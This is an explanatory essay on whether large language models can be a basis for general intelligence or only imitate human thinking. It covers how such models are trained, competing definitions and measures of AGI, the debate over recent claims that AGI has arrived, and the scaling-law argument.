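# Large language models as a basis for general intelligence or as imitations of human thinking

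## How language models are built and what the two sides claim

A large language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers first train to predict text that people wrote. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, researchers have disagreed about where this training can lead. One side thinks language models are a sound basis for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth and level of human cognitive ability. The science writer George Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of the term has shifted. The other side holds that the models reproduce the products of human thinking, including its faults, without the reasoning behind them. Each position has weaker and stronger versions, and people who seem to disagree are often talking about different versions or about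 different stages of building a model.

### From text prediction to a working system

A language model handles text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability, "a" and "located" a little, and "seventeen" almost none. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

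The probabilities depend on the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, which start out random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model receives stretches of real text. If it gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss for that token is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. An algorithm works out how each parameter affected the loss, adjusts them all slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next stretch. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the tokens the model is trained to predict.

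At the end of this stage, the model, called a base model, continues text rather than answering questions. In *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) gave GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI, the words "who was the president in 1880". It continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and invented details of a career. On the web, a fragment like that is usually followed by more about the person. When she added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as more text to continue.

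Developers therefore turn to instruction tuning, training the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. The loss is the same as before and only the text is different. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, something scores them, and the algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. Sometimes the score reflects what human raters prefer. For tasks with checkable answers, a program can score the answer by comparing the final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running the code against its tests. No reference text supplies the right next token at this stage, and a method that no person ever wrote down scores as well as a familiar one if the result is correct.

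Reinforcement learning of this kind produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model the company released that September, says the training teaches models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The written steps do not record all of the computation. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra reuses some of its internal layers, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka objects that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the written steps. Every network does hidden computation before each token, and making a model larger can also reduce the number of steps it needs to write.

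The last component is the harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A harness lets a model search the web, run programs or operate a computer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so long jobs need memory outside that window. According to OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes from one context window to the next in the company's Codex harness and search earlier windows for anything the notes left out. None of this changes the model's parameters.

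A 2026 system is a pretrained model plus all of these additions. Anthropic says that Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its June 2026 models, went through pretraining and then "substantial post-training and fine-tuning". An argument about "text predictors" may therefore not apply to such a system, depending on what the phrase means. Piper holds that prediction describes only the first stage and that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the later ones. One of her readers replied that every language model outputs next-token probabilities at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts them, and that nearly all the information is already in the base model.

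Both are partly right. The output format never changes, but the training objective does, since reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no true next token to predict. Neither measures how much ability each stage contributes. The reader's remark about the base model has some merit, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen successful attempts, so the base model must already succeed sometimes.

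### GPT-3 and the "stochastic parrots" paper

Language models long predate this dispute. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. For decades the usual kind was the n-gram model, which predicted each word from about five preceding words or fewer. The transformer, the network design behind most current models, draws on far longer stretches of text. Transformers kept improving as developers made them larger and gave them more data, and researchers call the regularities in this improvement scaling laws. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about five hundred times as many as BERT, the Google model that many language researchers were then using. It could take on a range of tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. It was also much more capable than the small GPT-2 in the president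 example. In one sample that Bender and colleagues reprint, GPT-3 responded to a prompt about a Russian mercenary group with on-topic questions and answers.

Some people took this as a sign that general ability might follow from size. Bender and colleagues thought the field was being misled. Most of their paper is about harms, including energy use, biased training data and datasets too large for anyone to document. It became famous partly because of a dispute at Google, which employed several of its authors and wanted them to withdraw the paper or remove their names. Timnit Gebru's job there ended over the dispute in December 2020.

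"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" bases its argument about what language models can do on linguistics. A language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. The paper argues that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contains only the forms. On this view, the output reads well because readers supply the meaning themselves. They interpret a text by picturing someone with intentions and shared knowledge behind it, even when nobody is there. The paper also discounts high test scores, because other researchers had removed spurious cues from test data and found that models had been relying on them. It concludes that a language model is a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" without reference to meaning, and calls it a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

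These steps do not all apply equally well to newer models. The evidence about spurious cues came from BERT and related models, so anyone applying it to a 2026 model has to run the tests again. The observation about readers explains how people could be fooled, but people would interpret fluent text the same way if the system that produced it did understand. Only the premise about form and meaning is meant to hold for text-trained systems of any size. Astra falls partly outside that premise because its training data included more than a billion images as well as more than ten trillion tokens of text, according to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

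The views of Bender and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, have since diverged. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term that refers to no particular imminent technology. Mitchell, who signed the 2021 paper under a pseudonym, co-wrote a 2025 paper advising against autonomous AI agents on safety grounds. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the history of the metaphor, interprets the 2025 paper as granting the models abilities far beyond parroting.

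### How much the basis claim asserts

The strongest version of the claim that language models are a basis for general intelligence is that next-token prediction alone will produce AGI if pretraining is scaled up with more parameters, text and computing power. Few researchers seem to believe this. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a survey of 475 researchers, published by the AI society AAAI in March 2025, in which 76% thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. "Current approaches" is vague, though. Reasoning models already existed by then, so some respondents may have had more than pretraining in mind, and none had seen the systems of 2026.

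A more cautious version of the claim is that pretraining is enough for AGI when combined with further training, memory and tools. This is close to what the leading companies build; OpenAI credits Astra to combined work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). But "further training, memory and tools" has no clear boundary. If someone attached a separate planning program to a language model and the combination reached AGI, both sides could claim the result. The claim stays testable only if the language model does the central work, and the additions train it, supply it with information or act on its output.

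The most modest version treats a language model as one useful component of a larger system, and several well-known critics leave room for this. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that systematic reasoning needs explicit symbols, with variables and rules, which neural networks do not provide on their own. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, he grants that language models have rich internal representations, and he once put the chance that current approaches would fail to scale to AGI at about 90%. He doubts that a language model can be the whole system, which is compatible with using one as a part.

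François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, made a different complaint, about the direction of research. In a 2024 remark that Afifi-Sabet (2026) reprinted in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, he said that OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to ten years. He was objecting to the neglect of other ideas, so even if he was right, a language model could still be a useful component. The remark is also old for this field. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third test in Chollet's series.

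### What the imitation claim is about

When critics call a language model an imitator, they may be describing its training, its mistakes or the process behind its output.

The training objective is imitation in pretraining, where the loss measures how far the model's probabilities are from what a person wrote, and in instruction tuning. It is no longer imitation once a program scores the results. The imitated text is also no longer all written by people. OpenAI lists text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among Astra's training data, along with material that experienced professionals made for the purpose. Astra therefore learned in part to match the output of earlier models, which had themselves been through reinforcement learning.

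If language models' errors are copied human errors, models should go wrong where the writers of their training text go wrong, and in the same direction. Failures on tasks that almost everybody finds easy do not fit this prediction, because there is no common human error to copy. Some of these failures have more ordinary causes. For example, a model that receives "strawberry" as two or three tokens does not receive the individual letters. A strange mistake is therefore evidence against copying as its explanation, whatever else it may show, although critics sometimes present strange and human-looking mistakes together as signs of mimicry.

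Some critics also claim that no reasoning lies behind the output. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025, in a passage that Piper quotes, that language models "do not think and feel but instead mimic and mirror". *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* finds seven separate claims under the parrot label, and they call for different evidence. Experiments can test whether a model's competence is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar problems, but no test score could refute the claim that reasoning requires consciousness or a social standing in which one answers for what one says.

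A related mistake is to treat evidence that language models do not think as people do as proof that they do not think at all. *In defense of stochastic parrots* defends the metaphor by arguing that parrots do not understand words the way humans do. Someone can accept that the same is true of language models and still think that they reason in their own way. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?* (2026) asks the more demanding question of whether a model can reproduce human thought processes in addition to human behaviour. It uses individual researchers' publications as a record of how each of them thinks. A model that failed such a test would have failed to think like a particular person, but it might still reason.

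### Which claims can be true together

| | Scaling pretraining is enough | Pretraining with further training, memory and tools is enough | A language model is a useful component |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training objective is imitation | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The errors are copied human errors | Consistent, if an AGI may err as people do | Consistent; later training may remove some errors | Consistent; other parts may catch errors |
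| There is no reasoning behind the output | Inconsistent, if AGI requires reasoning | Inconsistent if said of the finished system; consistent if said only of the base model | Consistent |

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that a model that learned by imitation could still be reasoning. People often assume it cannot be, which he calls a confusion between how a model was trained and how it works. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training by prediction favours whatever internal process predicts well, and where the text contains arithmetic, that process could be arithmetic. He adds that, according to an influential theory in neuroscience, the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory input, though he allows that the parallel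 is inexact.

By this argument, a system trained by imitation can reason, but a particular model may not. A memorised table of common sums would predict most of the arithmetic on the web about as well as real addition would, and would do worse only on sums that are rare or absent in the training text. Researchers have to run experiments on a model to find out whether it has learned the table or addition.

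A model that doesn't reason can also still be useful as a component of a larger system. For example, a model could propose mathematical proofs by loose association while a separate program checks each line against the rules of logic. Most of the proposals would fail, but any that passed would be a valid proof, however the model produced it. This arrangement needs a reliable checker, so it suits mathematics and programming far better than something like career advice.

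## What general intelligence means and whether current models have it

Musser points out that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. One reason is that the term covers both how wide a range of tasks a system can do and how well it does them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because models could do things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Agüera y Arcas also thinks that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Someone who uses the term that way will deny that a machine is AGI even if it matches people at everything.

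Most definitions of general intelligence set the required level of ability by comparison with people. They differ in which people and which tasks they use, so the same model can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

### Passing as human in conversation

In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden partners and tries to tell the machine from the person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine side by side and then pick the human. In March 2025, they found that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when the researchers told it to adopt a humanlike persona, as the university's Erika Johnson reports. Judges would pick a machine half the time if they couldn't tell it from a person, so they picked GPT-4.5 more often than the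 real person. They picked it 36% of the time without the persona instruction, and picked ELIZA, a scripted chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

By this standard, a language model passed in early 2025, but the gap between 73% and 36% is a reason to interpret that result cautiously. GPT-4.5 had the same parameters in both conditions, so it had whatever general intelligence it had in both, yet some extra instructions roughly doubled its score. Five minutes of chat also gives a judge little chance to set a problem that requires real knowledge or sustained thought.

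### The abilities of a well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more demanding standard. It counts a machine as AGI if it matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the kinds of tests that psychologists give to people. The abilities tested come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human cognition that psychologists built by finding which test scores tend to rise and fall together. There are ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100 means AGI. The definition deliberately leaves out physical skills and specialised job knowledge.

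| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The most striking score is the zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something and remember it later. The tasks include remembering the gist of a story and applying a user's corrections over time without a reminder. A model can keep such information only in its context window or an outside file.

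GPT-5 was therefore a little over halfway to AGI by this measure. As of August 2026, the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's 57% doesn't directly show how Astra or its rivals would score. Astra's saved notes, for instance, might help it with some of the memory tasks. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to test the underlying abilities and are wary of tasks that a system can complete by compensating for an ability it lacks, so they might not accept a file of notes as memory.

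A total below 100 also does not prove that a system lacks general intelligence in the everyday sense. A deaf scholar would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would doubt that she is generally intelligent.

### Why the choice of average matters

Adding up scores across domains lets strengths in some offset weaknesses in others. Suppose one system scores 50 on each of two abilities, and another scores 100 on the first and 0 on the second. The arithmetic mean is 50 for both systems. The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, is √(50 × 50) = 50 for the balanced system and √(100 × 0) = 0 for the uneven one.

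Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the ordinary average makes GPT-5 look more general than it is. Human abilities depend on one another, since reasoning draws on working memory and learning needs durable storage, and a complex machine is often only as good as its weakest part. His measure uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent *p*. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ the average is

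((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

At *p* = 1 this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. The lower the exponent, the more a weak score drags down the result:

| Two scores | *p* = 1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 | *p* = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 90 and 10 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 18 |
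| 100 and 0 | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Fourati computes this for every exponent from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results, so that no single exponent decides the matter. GPT-4 comes out at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. (He starts from an ordinary average of 58 for GPT-5, one point above the figure in the latest version of the framework.)

Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but it should be zero because one of the model's ten scores is zero. He replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and the result depends on which number he uses. A number one hundred times smaller would give about 10. The overall figure of 24% depends less on this choice, and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

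Fourati supports his measure by noting that the strongest version of GPT-5 scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the second of François Chollet's reasoning tests, which is much closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because the 18% and 24% are on different scales, and their closeness could easily be chance.

His idea also raises the problem of where one ability stops and the next begins. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning is an average that includes a zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. When Fourati takes a geometric mean inside that domain as well, the 70% falls to 19%. If someone divided human abilities finely enough, most people would have a zero somewhere too. The measure is useful for locating bottlenecks, but it doesn't establish how evenly developed a mind has to be to count as general.

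### Economically valuable work and the "AGI era"

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically ...". This definition is based on results, regardless of how a system does the work or whether its abilities resemble a person's. Hanna and Bender complain that definitions of AGI tend to suit the economic arrangements of whoever is trying to build it.

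OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said at the press briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and that he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He closed with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", but was more guarded when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report from The New Stack reprinted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He also said that no contract depended on the term any longer, as OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft had. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

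Taken literally, the charter's definition excludes Astra, because a great deal of paid work is physical. If the definition covers only work done at a computer, the case that Astra meets it is stronger but still incomplete. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, recounts OpenAI's report that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary software, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes per task. These results compare Astra only with another model. To show that Astra outperforms people at most valuable work, OpenAI would have to compare it with workers on tasks that represent what people are paid to do.

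Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who championed the idea of AGI when most of the field avoided it, has been using Astra. He told Musser that it does only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. He meant this as a reason for doubt, but a machine that can do much of what Goertzel does performs rather well by the standard of an educated adult.

### The argument that current models already have it

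Seven months before Astra, four academics in San Diego had argued in Nature that AGI was here. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, come from philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science. The summaries by Johnson and in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* allow a reconstruction in five premises:

1. General intelligence is sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive ability, and clear cases show what is sufficient. Humans have it. A pocket calculator does not.
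2. Individual people have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every field or making revolutionary discoveries, so it does not require any of these.
3. People attribute general intelligence to one another on the evidence of behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside anyone's head. The same standard should apply to machines.
4. Current language models show breadth and depth comparable to those of people who clearly have general intelligence.
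5. None of the known differences between models and people cancels that evidence.

It follows that, by reasonable standards, current models are generally intelligent.

We infer intelligence from behaviour by accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for the evidence, a method called inference to the best explanation. If a student solves one unfamiliar physics problem after another, the best explanation is usually that she understands physics. No single answer is conclusive, but the evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues sort the evidence about models into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific work, which few humans manage. They hold that the leading models of early 2026 had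 reached the expert tier, and that this was already stronger evidence of intelligence than people ask of one another.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that no difference between models and people cancels the evidence. Chen and colleagues defend this claim mainly by pointing to people, real or imagined, who have the same shortcoming. They compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories and cognitive biases. To the objection that models lack bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models also wait for instructions, but Chen and colleagues argue that an oracle that gave accurate answers only when consulted would still be intelligent. They accept that models need far more data than children do, and answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well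 as one who took a single year.

Several philosophers who commented on Daily Nous thought these answers were too quick. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues begin their Nature article with a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then dismiss movement tasks as a human-centred demand, although the definition was itself centred on humans. They could fix this by explicitly excluding motor skills, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. Will Conner's objection about agency is harder to answer. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. The oracle example does not answer his objection, because he could deny that an oracle has *general* intelligence.

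The chess comparison has a similar weakness, because it works only if intelligence is a level of skill. Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so by his definition the slower learner is less intelligent. Joscha Bach, another early advocate of AGI research, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person has and would learn and reason much better.

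### Whether behaviour is enough

Other critics reject holding people and machines to the same behavioural standard. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, distinguishes what intelligence is from how anyone could tell that a system has it. Good evidence of intelligence in people might be poor evidence of it in something else.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin made the most developed version of this case in a comment on Daily Nous. He imagines a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table, which lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. The machine would behave impeccably, but nobody would call it intelligent, so he concludes that intelligence cannot consist in behaviour. Maudlin accepts that behaviour is evidence of intelligence, but he thinks an inference to the best explanation has to use everything one knows. A shopper can ordinarily tell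 real fruit at a glance, but a glance is no longer enough once she learns that many people have been making convincing fakes and that the shop may stock them. He argues that it is likewise relevant that engineers built a language model and that it never grew up or went to school.

The look-up table shows that intelligence cannot be defined by behaviour. It is a weaker objection to inferring intelligence from behaviour, because no real model could be such a table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of one hundred words, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that size is irrelevant, and that language models show how compact an unintelligent system with good output can be. But this assumes that the models are unintelligent, which is the matter in dispute. As with the memorised table of sums, only experiments can show whether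 a model relies only on a compressed stock of patterns.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers optimise language models to produce the signs that people read as thought. He calls it circular to use the same tests to build a system and to judge it. This is a good objection to evidence from conversation, because training on human writing and human ratings would produce a humanlike manner with or without intelligence behind it. The objection is much weaker against checkable results. Salvaggio concedes that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. He would still refuse to call such a machine intelligent, since by intelligence he means an inner state that makes discernment possible.

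In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) says that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes, when only the human mind is one. In his view, nobody fully understands how brains produce thought, and intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do. But the statistical optimisation of token prediction accounts for language models' behaviour without any appeal to understanding. He says that establishing AGI would require behaviour that this known mechanism cannot fully explain.

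No physical system could meet this requirement. A complete account of the neurons in a person's brain would also explain everything she says, but it would hardly show that she had never been intelligent. Vannacci also conflates two kinds of knowledge. Engineers know how they trained a model and what arithmetic it performs, but they mostly do not know what procedure the trained network follows when it solves a particular problem. Leon Bergen, who wrote the Nature paper with three others, told Johnson that people have built very capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Vannacci and Maudlin are right that people and models do not start from the same background evidence. That is a reason to ask for more evidence about models, including evidence from inside them, but it doesn't show that such evidence could never be enough.

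### Whether any intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, rejects a premise that both sides usually share. He holds that human intelligence is itself specialised. It seems general to people because the problems they can think of are the ones their minds can handle. On this view "artificial general intelligence" is a misnomer, and "human-level" is the most that anyone can sensibly claim. (This is separate from his argument that machines need world models, internal representations for predicting what follows from an action.)

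The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) goes further and doubts that "human-level" names one thing either. Human intelligence consists of many related abilities, and the history of intelligence testing shows how easily people mistake them for a single quantity. So the answer to the question in the Nature article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another. Chen and colleagues address the position that general intelligence does not exist even in humans. In a passage that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran quotes on Daily Nous, they call it coherent but set it aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI.

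Easwaran thinks the best case for a truly universal notion of intelligence is a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define an agent's intelligence as its expected reward, summed over every environment that a computer program could describe. Each environment is weighted by 2^(−*K*), where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program describing it, so simpler environments count more. Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program. The definition still shows that generality can come in degrees. LeCun may be right that people fall far short of the maximum, but we can still sensibly ask whether a machine covers the range that people cover.

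### The Marcus-Brundage bet

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, tried to settle their differences with a list of tasks. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed that if AI can perform eight of ten tasks by that date, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Both men said that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general. The tasks are:

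- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it
- do the same for a new novel
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
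- write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize
- write screenplays good enough for an Oscar
- make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

AI must produce the books, screenplays and discoveries with little or no human involvement. Since these are three of the ten tasks, Brundage cannot win unless AI completes at least one of them. The bet therefore sets a higher standard than Chen and colleagues do, and most well-educated adults would not meet it.

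*2025 in AI predictions*, a review of forecasts, reports that Marcus predicted during 2025 that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day Astra was released, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them. Marcus is a party to the bet, and its terms are more generous to AI than his statement suggests. A panel of judges must decide whether each task is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, so a task can count even if nobody has built a system for it. The two men also made the task about proofs easier. A system can now pass it by translating 20 papers out of 20, provided the papers rely on mathematics that existing formal libraries cover or nearly cover.

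In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because an AGI would not have needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it for months. Because of that guidance, the proof does not seem to count as a discovery made with little or no human involvement. But the need for guidance is a less convincing argument about AGI in general, since human mathematicians also rely on collaborators, and very few of them could have proved the hypothesis with any amount of help. Marcus has a stronger point about breadth. The work relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of more than two million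 lines of formal mathematics, and fields such as medicine have nothing comparable.

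## The argument that predicting text leads to general ability

People who think language models are a basis for general intelligence need to explain why practice at predicting text should give a network such varied abilities as translating, programming and proving theorems. The usual explanation has four steps:

1. To predict text more and more accurately, a model has to represent more and more of whatever produced the text.
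2. Prediction error falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, text and computing power.
3. Models with lower prediction error have broader abilities.
4. This continues far enough to reach general intelligence before the text, the money or the computing power runs out.

The scaling hypothesis is the belief that scaling up will keep producing new abilities. Any of the four steps could be wrong even if the others are right. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was for years the argument's best-known defender, now doubts that scaling alone is enough.

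### Prediction as compression

The loss is easiest to interpret in bits, which means taking the logarithm to base 2. A probability of 0.5 for the right token costs 1 bit, 0.9 costs about 0.15 bits and 0.01 costs about 6.6. (One bit is about 0.69 of the natural-logarithm units in the first section.)

These are bits in the ordinary sense of computer storage. If a sender and a receiver have copies of the same model, the sender has to transmit only enough information to pick out each word from the model's predictions. A technique called arithmetic coding keeps the whole message within about two bits of the summed losses. Each word from a vocabulary of 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits without a model, but only 1 bit with a model that gives every correct word a probability of one half. So a model that predicts a text better also compresses it better.

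Compression was central to the case Sutskever made in March 2023, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, interviewed him the day after GPT-4 came out. In the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he says that to compress data really well "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it". Multiplication is a simple example, since a table of all 810,000 products of two three-digit numbers takes up about two megabytes, while a program that multiplies takes up a few hundred bytes. If a text is full of such products and the model has limited room, multiplying is by far the most compact way to predict them.

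However, training may not find the most compact solution. The algorithm makes many small changes that each reduce the loss a little, and it can end up with shortcuts for multiplication that get the last digit and rough size of the product right but the middle digits wrong.

### The detective novel

Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective says "the criminal is", and the model has to predict the name that comes next. Sutskever argues that a model can predict the name well only if it has understood the story.

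If there are eight suspects and the model cannot tell which of them did it, it gives the correct name a probability of 1/8, for a loss of 3 bits. If the model has followed the clues and gives the name a probability of 0.9, the loss falls to 0.15 bits. Understanding the plot therefore reduces the loss on that name by 2.85 bits.

But the model could save most of those bits without solving the mystery. Crime writers rarely make the first suspect guilty, and they often choose a prominent character whom the reader has stopped suspecting. If learning these conventions raises the probability to 0.5, the model saves 2 of the 2.85 bits. The saving is also tiny over a whole book. Across 100,000 words, 2.85 bits is about 0.00003 bits per word, and a model might gain more by predicting commas better. Training therefore rewards the model only weakly for following the clues, and for a long time there are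 easier ways to reduce the loss. Supporters can reply that the easier ways eventually run out, and that most of the remaining gains require understanding.

There is some direct evidence that prediction leads a network to represent more than word patterns. Before the first GPT model, Alec Radford and others at OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. Sutskever told Huang that they found a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable, although nobody had told the network which reviews were. The result is modest, since words like "terrible" reveal the reviewer's opinion. It supports the first step of the argument in the case of simple properties of a text, but a murderer's identity is much harder to infer.

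### Scaling laws

The second step has the best evidence. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a paper from OpenAI, showed that the loss on new text follows a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of text and the computing power used in training. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in one of these multiplies the reducible part of the loss by the same factor. A later and widely used version, as *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes it, is

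*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have because people's choice of words is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss due to the limited amount of training text. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations.

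Researchers estimate the constants by training many models and fitting the curve. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works with an exponent of about 0.35 for both terms. In that case a developer with more computing power should increase parameters and text by the same factor, the square root of the increase in computing power. The excess loss, meaning everything above *E*, then shrinks in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.175:

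| Computing power | Parameters and text, each | Excess loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| × 10 | × 3.2 | 67% |
| × 100 | × 10 | 45% |
| × 1,000 | × 32 | 30% |
| × 10,000 | × 100 | 20% |

Each halving of the excess loss takes about 52 times as much computing power. These diminishing returns are part of the scaling law, so critics who point them out have not shown that the law fails.

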